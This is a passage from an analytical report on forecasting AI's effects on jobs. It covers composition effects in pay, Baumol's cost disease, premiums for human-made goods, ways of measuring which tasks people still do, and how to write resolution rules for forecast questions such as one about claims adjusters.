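Two public series largely avoid composition effects. The Bureau's Employment Cost Index tracks what employers pay for a fixed mix of jobs, and the Atlanta Fed's Wage Growth Tracker compares the same people's pay a year apart. Neither covers single occupations, and the Atlanta series leaves out anyone who lost their job in between. For a named occupation, a forecaster can use CPS records to calculate average pay with the 2025 mix of ages and education held fixed.

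Average pay therefore needs the number of jobs and the fixed-mix figure beside it:

| Jobs | Average pay | Pay with the mix held fixed | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Rises | Flat | Low-paid workers left and nobody gained |
| Fall | Rises | Rises | Fewer people do the work, and those who remain earn more |
| Rise | Falls | Flat or rises | Employers are hiring beginners |
| Rise | Falls | Falls | More people can do the work, so it pays less |
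| Rise | Rises | Rises | Employers want more of this work |

The table also complicates the earlier case of the accounting clerks, whose numbers fell while their pay rose. Some of that increase must have come from the departure of people who only filed papers and added up columns, but we can't tell how much from average pay. The difference between the first and second rows matters a great deal for a claim that work "stays valuable", because in the first row even the people who kept their jobs gained nothing.

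### Share of consumer spending

The last of the four measures is the part of their budgets that buyers devote to a service:

$$c_k=\frac{p_kq_k}{\sum_j p_jq_j},$$

where $p_k$ is the price of service $k$ and $q_k$ is the quantity people buy. The United States has two main sources. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks households what they spend in its Consumer Expenditure Surveys, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, estimates spending from business records and other data.

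The two sources differ when someone other than the household pays. Healthcare took 8 percent of the average household's spending in the 2023 survey, but about twice that in the national accounts, which include what employers' insurance and government programs pay for patients. A change in insurance rules could therefore change the survey's figure even if people received the same care. The national accounts are better for measuring spending on care, and the survey is more useful for comparing rich and poor households.

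Spending data measure demand more directly than wages do, but the categories don't record who did the work. Imas opens his argument with Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and then reversed course. It concluded that customers valued hospitality and began hiring more baristas per store. Forecasters of relational work want this kind of evidence, but spending data count a latte as food away from home whether a machine or a barista made it. Customers' spending in that category could have stayed the same even if Starbucks had replaced every barista.

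### Baumol's cost disease

The price of human services can rise even when people don't want them more. In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained why after studying the finances of orchestras and theaters, and the effect is now known as Baumol's cost disease. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes as it did in Beethoven's time, while factories keep producing more per worker. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they will leave for other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods.

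Suppose that a barber gives a haircut in half an hour, a factory worker makes a shirt in half an hour, and both earn $20 an hour. With no other costs, a haircut and a shirt cost $10 each. The factory then doubles its output per worker while the price of a shirt stays at $10. Factory workers now produce $40 worth of shirts an hour, and competition for workers raises their wage to $40. Barbers need $40 as well, so a haircut costs $20. With $A_m$ for output per hour in the factory, $A_s$ for output per hour in the barbershop and $w$ for the common wage, the relative price of a haircut is

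$$\frac{p_s}{p_m}=\frac{w/A_s}{w/A_m}=\frac{A_m}{A_s}.$$

Nothing in the formula refers to how much people like haircuts.

Other indicators can mislead in the same way. Suppose the economy has 100 workers, 50 in each trade, and people always buy one haircut for every shirt. After the factory's improvement, about 67 barbers and 33 factory workers supply equal numbers of haircuts and shirts. The barbers' shares of jobs, the wage bill and consumer spending have each risen from 50 to about 67 percent, though nobody's taste has changed and relative pay is the same as before.

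Relative quantity, meaning how much of the service people buy compared with everything else, separates the cost disease from stronger demand. In the example, it stays at one haircut per shirt. If people had come to want haircuts more, or had started to favor them as they grew richer, they would have bought more haircuts per shirt even at the higher price. So the cost disease alone can explain a rising relative price when relative quantity is flat or falling, while a rise in both points to stronger demand.

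The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes price and quantity indexes for each category of consumer spending, so a forecaster can track the two separately. The cost disease explains much of the past pattern. *Baumol's Diseases* (Nordhaus, 2008) found that US industries with slow productivity growth from 1948 to 2001 had rising relative prices and falling relative output. A quantity index may include therapy sessions with software in the same category as sessions with a person, so hours worked in the occupation, from the CPS, are a useful check.

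The cost disease still benefits barbers, whose pay doubled, and Imas expects it to help keep people employed. That depends on employers competing for workers, which AI could end. In the example, barbers got a raise because the factory would otherwise have hired them. If an automated factory needs no workers, barbers' pay need not follow its productivity. A forecaster who relies on the cost disease should therefore expect relative pay to hold up, and should treat a fall in it as evidence against the forecast.

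### What buyers pay for human-made things

Where buyers can choose between human-made and machine-made versions of the same thing, the price difference is another indicator. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) calls it a human-provenance premium, which exists when buyers pay more for verified human work than for comparable AI output. If the human work sells for $p_H$ and the AI output for $p_A$, the premium is $p_H/p_A-1$. It differs from a Veblen effect, in which a high price itself attracts buyers because it signals status.

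Imas has tried to explain such a premium by people's wish to own what others can't have. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2024) describes experiments in which people offered more for a product as the experimenters barred more of the other participants from getting it. Imas reports that offers roughly doubled when people learned that a random group would be excluded. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off.

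With Graelin Mandel, Imas then applied the idea to AI. People bid for physical art prints, and the experimenters varied how much AI involvement the descriptions mentioned and whether they said there was one copy or many. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of human-made work and 21 percent to the value of AI-generated work.

The 44 percent compares a unique human print with a human print in many copies, so it is not the premium for human work over AI work. Dividing 1.44 by 1.21, the equivalent ratio for AI prints, gives 1.19, so uniqueness raises the price of human work relative to AI work by 19 percent. If human and AI prints sell for the same price in many copies, a unique human print is worth 19 percent more than a unique AI print. If AI prints in many copies are 20 percent more expensive, the unique human print is worth slightly less than the unique AI print.

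Experiments with other products have mostly found smaller premiums or none. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. Half believed Brown had written it, and half knew it came from AI. Halfway through, the experimenters stopped the story and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each person would give up, and how many minutes they would spend typing, to read the end. The readers who knew about the AI rated the story clearly lower, especially for authenticity, but on average they offered only 0.2 cents less, a difference well within chance. Even the 37 percent who said they would pay more for human writing did not do so.

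Surveys can be a poor way to resolve questions about spending, because people don't always spend what they say they would. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but they didn't have to spend any money to say so.

The experiment with computer games in *Creative destruction* used real payments and let the products differ in quality. Human designers had three rounds to improve a game with an AI coding agent, while a language model had one attempt at instructing the same agent. In the first study, players offered an average of 47 cents for a minute or more with an AI-designed game and 37 cents for a human-designed one, a human premium of about −21 percent. Professionals from creative industries did better than amateurs but worse than the AI.

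Telling players who had designed each game made no measurable difference. Across the pooled studies, the AI games' advantage was 6.8 cents when players didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. Telling them that a human designer would receive their payment didn't help the human-designed games either. But the estimate is not very precise. By a rough calculation from the reported significance test, players could still prefer human designers by six or seven cents, enough to cancel the AI's advantage.

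Results for music were more mixed. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They’re Told It’s AI* (2026) describes experiments by Jana Friedrichsen, Julia Schwarz and Michel Clement in which listeners liked AI-generated songs better than human-made ones. Listeners offered less to hear a song when they knew AI had made it, but this effect came mainly from pop. In a separate experiment with electronic dance music, a label made no difference to the ratings.

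People may pay for human origin when they get to own a unique object, such as a print, and care less about it in something they use for a few minutes. The pop songs don't fit that explanation well, and a preference for particular genres or artists may matter more. *Valuing AI Art* (2026) describes a planned auction experiment that would compare products more cleanly. It would use prints and mugs with haikus on them, including only items whose origin people can't guess and matching them on how much buyers would pay without knowing the origin. Differences in bids should then come from the label.

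### From an experiment to a labor market

Unlike a market, an experiment can hold quality constant. CGTrader, an online marketplace for 3D models used by architects and game designers, illustrates the difference. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’*, reports that AI made one in six of the models uploaded to the site. AI models accounted for 2.6 percent of sales and $1 in every $90 of revenue between June 2025 and May 2026. If the sales figure counts models sold, the average AI model sold for about 42 percent of the price of the average human-made one.

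CGTrader's chief executive attributes this very large human premium to quality, saying that buyers want very good models and people still make better ones. Only 5 percent of customers had tried an AI model and found that it worked well, while 20 percent had tried one and found it inadequate. The premium could therefore vanish if AI generated better models. The average human price could also rise even as human designers lost customers, if AI took over the cheap end of the market and left only the expensive models to people. A forecaster who uses the premium as an indicator should pair it with the number of human-made items sold.

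A premium for human work may still be too small to support a job. Suppose an artist has to charge $40 for a print to make a living and an AI print costs $5. A buyer willing to pay 50% more for human work would pay $7.50. The artist can stay in business only if the premium covers the whole difference in cost, which grows as AI gets cheaper. There may be no comparable AI price to put in the formula for a nurse or a teacher, because machines can't yet supply their physical presence.

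Buyers who prefer human-made products also need a label they trust, or they can't tell which products to pay for. In the game experiment, players who had not been told whether a game's designer was human put the chance of a human designer at 59.3 percent for AI games and 58.2 percent for human ones. Cara, a portfolio site for artists, offers a guarantee that work is human-made by banning AI-generated work. *Human-Provenance Verification* treats Cara as early evidence that the market is splitting, but not as evidence of a lasting price premium.

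Statistics on artists don't yet show the outcome either side expects. *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* compares US artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, before and after generative tools spread. Pay in the more exposed occupations did not fall relative to the others, and some estimates show a small increase. The evidence on employment is less clear, and jobs may well adjust before wages do. Average pay would also rise slightly if the lowest-paid artists had been the first to leave.

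## Measuring which tasks people still do

Data on jobs, pay and spending don't show whether a person still does the work, which is the last meaning of "stay valuable". Suppose two insurers each employ 100 claims adjusters. At one, software decides what every claim is worth, and the adjusters phone claimants with the result. At the other, software reads the forms, and the adjusters spend their days negotiating. OEWS would count 100 adjusters at each company.

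The job of bank teller survived the loss of some routine work, and the number of tellers exceeded projections for 1980. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) note in *Working with AI* that cash machines took over one of tellers' core tasks, but banks opened more branches, where tellers spent less time on deposits and more on relationships with customers.

### Change within occupations

*Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, by Freeman, Ganguli and Handel, uses O*NET's worker surveys to split the change in American work between 2005 and 2015 into the part that came from people moving between occupations and the part that came from occupations themselves changing. The split uses the same kind of calculation that isolates composition effects in average pay, with a small remainder for occupations whose survey answers and share of workers both changed.

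The share of workers who reported high freedom to make decisions fell from 71.5 to 66.8 percent. A slight shift toward occupations with more freedom added 0.5 points, but declines within occupations subtracted 4.5. A forecaster who followed only job counts would have thought that work involving decisions was becoming more common. Work in groups or teams rose by 5.6 points, 5.3 of which came from changes within occupations. Changes within occupations were larger than the effect of shifts between them for 222 of the 244 survey items.

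The finding may not carry over to a decade of advanced AI. Fewer than 8 percent of workers would have had to change occupation to produce the 2015 mix of occupations from the 2005 one, so shifts in the mix could not have contributed much. Freeman and colleagues also can't say why the work within occupations changed. They list software, management practices, competition and workers' education as possible causes.

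The composition effect applies to tasks as well as pay, because an occupation's average answers can change when its mix of workers changes. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found that between early 2023 and early 2026, occupations where AI's abilities grew most did not lose jobs relative to others. But the number of workers under 30 in them fell by about 8 percent for each standard deviation of that growth. Younger workers tend to do a narrower set of tasks than experienced ones. If insurers stop hiring the juniors who do the paperwork, the average adjuster will report using more judgment even if nobody's own job has changed.

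### Three kinds of task share

A task share is the part of a fixed list of tasks that people still do. The list has to be fixed, because people by definition do all the tasks that are left to them. If $h_k$ is the fraction of task $k$ that people do and $w_k$ is the weight of the task, the share is

$$S=\frac{\sum_k w_k h_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Setting every weight to 1 gives the share of tasks. Weighting tasks by the hours they took in a base year gives the share of working time, and weighting them by the value of their output in that year gives the share of output value. The value of a task's output could be what an outside firm would charge to do the task.

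Here is an invented week for one claims adjuster:

| Task | Hours, 2025 | Value, 2025 | Who does it in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter claims data | 14 | $250 | Software |
| Check coverage | 8 | $250 | Software |
| Write reports | 6 | $100 | Software |
| Inspect damage | 8 | $400 | A person |
| Negotiate settlements | 4 | $1,000 | A person |

People still do two of the five tasks (40 percent). Those tasks took 12 of the 40 hours (30 percent) and produced $1,400 of the $2,000 in value (70 percent). Someone could therefore say that people kept 70 percent of the work, measured by value, or lost 70 percent of it, measured by hours.

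The weights also have to stay at their 2025 values. If the cost of software's three tasks falls to $60 a week in total, people's share of value at 2035 prices is 96 percent, only because the software's tasks became cheap. Shares of working time can mislead in a similar way. The insurer now needs 30 adjusters for every 100 it had, and they spend their whole week inspecting and negotiating. These two tasks have gone from 30 to 100 percent of adjusters' time, while 70 of every 100 adjusters have lost their jobs.

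Weighting tasks by working time is best for forecasting whether there will be jobs. Weighting them by value is better for forecasting what employers will pay for judgment, but no public source records value by task. Counting tasks is easiest, though the result depends on how someone divided the list. If the table listed negotiating by phone and negotiating by letter separately, people would keep three of six tasks instead of two of five, and their share would rise from 40 to 50 percent.

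### O*NET ratings

O*NET's surveyors ask workers whether each task is part of their job and, if so, how often they do it. Answers to the first question are the closest thing to an official record of which tasks people have stopped doing. If nearly all claims adjusters say today that they examine claim forms, and only a third say so in 2035, most adjusters have probably handed that task to someone or something else.

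The survey answers are updated slowly and come from few people. According to Freeman and colleagues, each yearly release updates about 100 occupations and carries over the old ratings for some 800 others. A release from 2035 could therefore contain answers from 2029. Surveyors usually question 20 to 40 workers per occupation. If half of 30 surveyed workers say they do a task, the estimate for the whole occupation has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

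O*NET doesn't record how long a task takes. Its importance ratings are a poor substitute, because barbers rate sterilizing their instruments as highly as cutting hair.

### Estimates of time per task

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, convert O*NET's frequency answers into yearly counts, such as 2,080 for "hourly or more" and 260 for "daily". They then divide each task's count by the total for the occupation. The result is the task's share of working time only if every task takes equally long. Suppose someone takes a five-minute call every hour and spends a full week writing a report four times a year. The calls take about 173 hours a year and the reports 160, but the method gives the calls 520 times the weight of the reports. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may understate rare tasks that take a long time.

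The choice of weight also matters in real data. In their results, tasks that AI-powered software could speed up make up 42 percent of employment but 52 percent of the wage bill, because better-paid people do more of them.

In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the missing durations. They first asked a language model how long tasks take, but its answers added up to more hours than people work. So they instead asked GPT-5.2 which task takes longer in every pair of tasks within an occupation, and used the answers to rank the tasks. They then used a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under a set of constraints, to find durations that fit the ranking and O*NET's frequencies and filled a seven-hour day.

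Many different sets of task durations can fit the same ranking. If someone takes ten calls and writes one report a day, and the report takes longer than a call, the calls could last 6 minutes and the report 6 hours, or the calls 30 minutes and the report 2 hours. The program chooses the durations with the widest gap between the longest and the shortest task. Most occupations have many more tasks, which narrows the range of valid solutions, but in an average occupation other valid solutions still differed from the published one by up to 1.5 hours a day. For 64 percent of occupations, no solution fit the whole ranking, so the researchers dropped part of it.

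They checked the durations against the judgment of 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations. The program's ranking agreed with the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical worker's did. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how accurate the program is for the other 871 occupations.

Weighting tasks by the time they take changed which jobs look open to AI. By one common measure, language models could help with 44 percent of massage therapists' tasks, such as keeping treatment records, but those tasks take up only 16 percent of their time. For actuaries, the share rose from 37 percent of tasks to 89 percent of time, because they spend most of their day calculating and analyzing.

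These estimates are useful as fixed weights for a forecast written today, but they would be a bad way to resolve it in 2035. A newer model might rank the tasks differently even if the work had not changed, and the frequencies would still come from O*NET's old answers. The estimates also don't show whether a person or a machine did the task.

O*NET's tasks are also so broad that one can combine judgment with other work without listing it separately. Dominski and colleagues split about 19,000 tasks into some 99,000 smaller ones. Preparing a tax return, for instance, includes gathering documents, calculating, reviewing, talking to the client and authorizing the return. A preparer who only authorizes what software has produced could truthfully tell a surveyor that they still prepare tax returns.

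### Asking workers directly

Workers know which tasks they did yesterday, but few regular surveys ask them in enough detail. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the American Time Use Survey, which has recorded for over two decades how Americans spend their days, is too coarse to distinguish between tasks at work. Surveys of how many workers use AI don't show which tasks people still do, because someone can use AI every day and do all the same tasks as before.

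A survey of an occupation also reaches only people who still have the job, so it would miss the 70 adjusters who lost theirs.

### Usage logs

People may still do the tasks that appear in AI companies' usage logs, which some exposure scores rely on. Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft sorted 200,000 Copilot conversations from January to September 2024 into 332 work activities. They recorded what the user wanted to achieve separately from what the AI did, and in 40 percent of conversations the two had no activity in common. For example, when someone asks how to fix a dishwasher, the user's activity is repairing equipment, which the person still does, while the AI's activity is explaining.

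The main weakness of these logs is that they record only work that involved AI. If Copilot helped in 1,000 settlement negotiations, people might have conducted another 500 without it, or 5 million. The logs also don't show what people have stopped doing. An adjuster who asks for a policy summary may still read the policy. A driver who asks for help arguing with an insurer might otherwise have accepted the first offer, in which case AI has added a negotiation rather than replacing one.

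Each company also sees only its own users. Tomlinson and colleagues note that people use ChatGPT more for writing and Claude more for coding and mathematics. The number of activities that made up three quarters of Copilot use rose from 20 to 28 in nine months, but Tomlinson's team thinks this was probably because different people had started using it.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, avoid one of these problems because they know their users' occupation. Among the 1,819 scientists they studied on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages about science. But message counts don't measure time spent on each task, since a biologist could send forty messages about a draft and none about a week at the lab bench.

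Anthropic adjusts its figures for how often Claude succeeds at each task and how important the task is to the job. The adjusted figures better estimate how much of an occupation's work Claude can do, but people may still be doing that work themselves.

### Records from inside AI companies

A company that studies its own staff can also count the work they do without AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives the closest figure to a true task share that any AI company has published. Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

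IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, chat messages and documents and grouped them into 378 narrow categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. Claude led 26 percent of the work, meaning that it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised, so people still had a part in that work. No category reached full autonomy.

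The index weights tasks by the time people spend on them, so it measures shares of working time. A forecaster would need to know which period's hours it uses. If it uses current hours, a task loses weight as Claude takes it over, and the index understates the change.

A bigger problem is that Claude rates its own contribution and outsiders can't reproduce the ratings. The evaluation group METR got unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could also change the index or stop publishing it long before 2035.

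### Why a success rate is not a share of work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, reports that its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

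The 46 percent success rate covers only the tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to delegate to agents, so it doesn't measure the share of all the company's research that agents do. If researchers delegate a share $d$ of their work and agents have a success rate $p$, agents complete a share $d\times p$ of all the work. At a success rate of 46 percent, they complete about 5 percent of the work if researchers delegate a tenth of it, and 23 percent if researchers delegate half.

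Agents' success rate on delegated tasks can fall while they do more of the work. Suppose researchers delegate 20 of every 100 tasks and agents complete half of them, or 10. Later, researchers trust the agents with 60 of every 100 tasks, including harder ones, and agents complete 40 percent of them, or 24.

The success rate on delegated tasks can also rise without better AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task and increased the share of checks from 30 to 60 percent, overall success would rise from 41 to 57 percent. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the reported rise may come from better choices about what to delegate.

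The grading adds some uncertainty because an AI classifier judged success and OpenAI left out tasks with an unclear outcome, according to its earlier report on the same subject, from September. In the half year that report covers, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Agents' working hours would be an even worse measure. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. If that time counted as labor, agents would account for 85 percent of all hours worked, regardless of how much of their output the researchers threw away.

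### A task question that could resolve

None of these sources can settle a forecast about human performance, so someone would have to collect the data. The most useful quantity is the total time people spend on a judgment task, because it reflects both the number of jobs and what people do in them. A question could read: "In May 2035, will US claims adjusters in total spend at least half as many hours per working day negotiating settlements as in May 2027?"

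The number of adjusters would come from OEWS and the hours from a survey every two years with the same wording: "On your last working day, how many minutes did you spend reaching agreement on settlements with claimants, lawyers or repairers? Count only conversations and messages that you conducted yourself." Multiplying the two gives the total. With an invented starting figure of 1.5 hours per adjuster, the results could look like this:

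| | Adjusters | Negotiating hours per adjuster per day | Total hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 356,000 | 1.5 | 534,000 |
| 2035, if software negotiates | 356,000 | 0.3 | 107,000 |
| 2035, if software does the paperwork | 178,000 | 3.0 | 534,000 |

The number of jobs could stay the same even if people had lost most of the negotiating, or collapse even if they still did all of it. A question about whether people still do the negotiating would resolve "no" if software negotiates and "yes" if software only does the paperwork.

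The survey would be cheap. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid $15 each to 86 people they recruited online, and 52 passed the checks for attention and understanding, so each usable answer cost about $25. If individual answers vary by about 1.5 hours, 400 usable answers would give the average to within roughly 10 percent. That would cost about $10,000 per round, or $50,000 for the five rounds from 2027 to 2035, before fees and staff. The question uses a fall by half as its threshold because a fall by a twentieth would be within the margin of error.

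Recruiting enough adjusters would be harder than paying them. At the same pass rate, 400 usable answers require about 660 recruits, and about one in 435 American workers is an adjuster. A representative online panel would need nearly 290,000 working members to include that many. The organizers would probably have to recruit through insurers or professional associations, and insurers might prefer to refer staff who do the most interesting work.

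The answers would be imperfect because people misremember how they spent their time, and in 2035 some may have an AI agent fill in the form. Adjusters may disagree about whether a letter that software drafted and they approved counts as their own, so the question should include an example that settles this. A year with many hurricanes would raise the hours regardless of AI. If insurers moved the negotiating to lawyers or customer service staff, the question would count it as lost even though people still did it.

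No government agency has committed to running such a survey, so resolving the question also depends on somebody paying for it until 2035. If the survey stopped, the best fallback would be the share of adjusters who tell O*NET's surveyors that negotiating is part of their job, though that figure could be several years old by then.

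## Writing resolution rules that survive changes in the statistics

Unless its rules allow for changes, a question about 2035 works only if the government counts the same thing in the same way for ten years, which it rarely does. Between 2015 and 2025, the OEWS survey changed its occupation codes, industry codes, sample size and estimation method, according to the history in BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*. Forecasters can write clauses that specify in advance how a question will resolve if such a change occurs.

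### When the categories change

Because OEWS pools three years of responses, BLS needs three years to adopt a new version of the SOC. After the 2018 revision, the May 2019 and May 2020 estimates used a hybrid of old and new codes, including some combinations that exist in neither version. The estimates did not fully follow the 2018 codes until May 2021. A forecast question written in 2015 about a detailed occupation in May 2020 might have had no matching row in the table.

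The next revision will affect every question about 2035. BLS's *2028 SOC Revision* schedules the final list of occupations for 2027 and its first use by government agencies for 2028. The government has asked the public whether to merge some occupations and whether to add new ones, possibly including care workers. A new care category could include people now counted in other occupations, so a forecast about nursing assistants might fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

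Metaculus fixes the categories in its occupation questions. If the codes change, the questions resolve "according to the 2025 classifications, using crosswalks to map the data back". A crosswalk is a table that matches the categories of an old classification to those of a new one. It works well when BLS renames an occupation or splits it, because the parts add up to the old total. When BLS merges occupations, a crosswalk shows which ones went into the new category but not how many people each contributed. In May 2017, for example, OEWS replaced 21 detailed occupations with broader ones because employers had trouble telling similar jobs apart.

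A question therefore needs a rule for dividing a merged category. The simplest assumes that the old occupation keeps the share $s$ of the merged jobs that it had in the base year. If its jobs really changed by $a$ percent and the other jobs in the category by $g$ percent, the rule reports a change of

$$sa+(1-s)g.$$

If BLS merged claims adjusters with insurance underwriters, adjusters would make up 75 percent of the merged category, based on May 2025 employment. If adjusters' jobs then fell by 5 percent while underwriters' jobs rose by 10 percent, adjusters' jobs would count under the rule as having fallen by only 1.3 percent. The distortion is much smaller when the occupation dominates the merged category. If it held 90 percent of the jobs, a 10-point gap between the two growth rates would move the result by one point.

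Forecasters can also ask about a group of occupations from the start, so that movements within the group don't affect the answer. A question about programmers and software developers together would resolve the same way if employers relabeled one as the other. But it couldn't show whether AI had hurt programmers more than developers, which is the kind of difference that interests Levanon.

Sometimes a code stays the same but its coverage changes. In 2017, BLS moved some employers from the "private households" category, which OEWS leaves out, to services for the elderly and people with disabilities, which it covers. BLS warns that the May 2017 estimates may show more jobs in the affected occupations as a result. A forecast that home care would grow could have come true that year even if the number of carers had not increased.

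An occupation's definition can also change while its code and title stay the same. BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* includes reporting overpayments and underpayments in its definition of claims adjusters. The May 2011 edition omits this and adds that adjusters may settle insurance claims. A question should therefore quote the definition or name the SOC version.

### When the figures are late, revised or imprecise

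Because each estimate pools three years of data, it is slow to show changes in an occupation's employment. The May 2025 estimates draw on six rounds of responses, the first from November 2022. If each round counts equally and 10 percent of an occupation's jobs vanished in January 2029, only one of the six rounds behind the May 2029 estimate would reflect the loss, and the estimate would fall by 1.7 percent. Layoffs across a whole industry show up sooner, because BLS updates each workplace's total headcount every year. AI is more likely to change which jobs a workplace needs, and the estimates reflect those changes more slowly. A forecast question about 2035 could use the May 2036 estimate, whose six rounds will center on early 2035.

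OEWS leaves out the self-employed, so a designer who resigns and freelances for the same clients counts as a lost job. Levanon therefore treats the falls he found among designers and translators as upper bounds until household surveys confirm them. A question writer can limit the question to employees or use the CPS, which includes freelancers but is far too small to track most single occupations. For example, about one in 480 US jobs belongs to a claims adjuster. If each of the 60,000 sampled households had one worker, the survey would reach about 125 adjusters a month, and the estimate of their number would have a margin of error of about 18 percent.

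Revisions matter most for questions about total employment. Each year BLS corrects its monthly payroll count against unemployment insurance records, and in September 2025 it gave a preliminary estimate that the March count was 911,000 jobs too high. That is 0.6 percent of all jobs, and more than half the growth that Metaculus forecasters expect between 2025 and 2027. In the CPS, BLS updates its population estimates each January without revising earlier months. The January 2025 update added about 2 million workers to the employment count, an increase that did not come from new hiring.

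A resolution rule can specify the first release of a statistic or the final one. The first release settles the question sooner and prevents anyone from holding out for a favorable revision, but the final figure is usually more accurate. If the question is about a change between two years, both figures should come from the same release, because otherwise a correction to the level will look like growth or decline.

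Sampling error limits how small an occupation a forecast can use. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) report *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* gives a relative standard error of 0.9 percent for its estimate of 293,780 claims adjusters, so the estimate is probably within about 1.8 percent of what a full count would show. The relative error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the occupation's size. An occupation of 10,000 people would therefore have a standard error near 5 percent, and its estimate would have to fall by about 14 percent before the fall was clearly more than chance. The smallest occupations are too small to use. BLS counted 310 farm labor contractors in May 2025, and a few workplaces more or less in the sample could change that number greatly.

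Standard errors don't include the error that arises when employers fail to respond, as BLS notes in its guidance on a related wage series. The appendix to *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, a study of workers leaving shrinking occupations, puts the usual nonresponse in OEWS at 20 percent. For the May 2025 estimates it was 34 percent. BLS fills the gaps with data from similar workplaces that did respond, typically ten. That works if the employers that didn't respond resemble those that did. If responding insurers had cut their adjusters by 5 percent and the others by 15 percent, the true fall would be about 8 percent, but the estimate would show 5. A resolution rule can't correct this error, but it can specify that the published estimate counts unless BLS withdraws it.

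The 2025 government shutdown delayed the May 2025 OEWS estimates and left a permanent gap in the CPS. BLS never collected the October 2025 CPS data, so that month has no official unemployment rate. A deadline several months after the usual release date would have allowed for the delay, but a question that depends on one month of the CPS needs a substitute in case that month is missing, such as the average of the months on either side.

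### Judges, fixed rules and annulment

A panel of judges can handle changes that nobody foresaw, such as a new occupation that takes over half of an old one's duties. A ruling by three economists, each working four hours at $200 an hour, would cost $2,400, which is little compared with a survey. A fixed rule costs nothing in 2035, but someone has to spend time now working out how the statistics might change.

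The larger cost of a panel is that forecasters have to predict the judges as well as the labor market. Take a forecaster who is 95 percent sure of the facts and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the judges will read them the other way. The honest forecast is then

$$0.95\times0.9+0.05\times0.1=0.86,$$

and the expected Brier penalty rises from 0.05 to 0.12, although the forecaster knows just as much about the labor market as before. A fixed rule that misfires has the same effect, but forecasters can read the rule and work out when it will misfire.

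Over ten years, some judges will retire, and others may go to work for AI companies. By 2035, they will also know how the decade turned out and whose reputation depends on their ruling. Naming substitutes in advance and asking the panel a narrow question both help. "Which published figures best match this definition?" leaves much less room for opinion than "Did claims adjusters decline?"

Annulling a question when both the rule and the judges fail can put forecasters who predicted large changes at a disadvantage. If AI transformed work so thoroughly that BLS abandoned its list of occupations, the questions that depended on that list would be annulled, and forecasters who had predicted upheaval would get no credit for being right. The rules for a question about large changes should therefore require trying a second source before annulment.

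### A question about claims adjusters

Levanon's 2026 predictions differ in how easily they can be resolved. He expects each OEWS release from 2027 on to show a deeper decline in clerical work, which readers can check every spring. He also expects the numbers of human resources specialists and insurance underwriters, which had almost stopped growing, to start falling, but he gives no date. He expects "pressure" on paralegals and junior analysts, but pressure has no defined measure, and OEWS doesn't separate junior analysts from senior ones.

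His most testable prediction is about claims adjusters, compensation and benefits specialists, and cost estimators. Employment in all three was growing or roughly flat, but he counts them among the codifiable jobs and expects them to "turn" within two to three years. Counting from mid-2026, that means by mid-2029. "Turn" presumably means that the number of jobs starts to fall, but the question writer still has three choices to make.

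The question uses the plain OEWS count because anyone can look it up. Reproducing Levanon's industry-adjusted growth takes a regression with his exact rules for weighting industries, dropping small cells and trimming extreme values. However, the plain count also reflects changes in the insurance industry as a whole.

The second choice is which year's estimate to use. The May 2028 estimate would be published before his deadline, but its earliest responses date from November 2025, before he made the prediction. The May 2029 estimate is the better test because all six of its survey rounds come after his prediction, although BLS won't publish it until 2030.

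The third is the threshold, which depends on sampling error. OEWS showed 324,230 claims adjusters in May 2025. The May 2029 estimate will share no responses with it, so the errors are independent. If both have a standard error of 0.9 percent, the margin of error on the change is

$$1.96\times\sqrt{0.9^2+0.9^2}\approx2.5\text{ percent},$$

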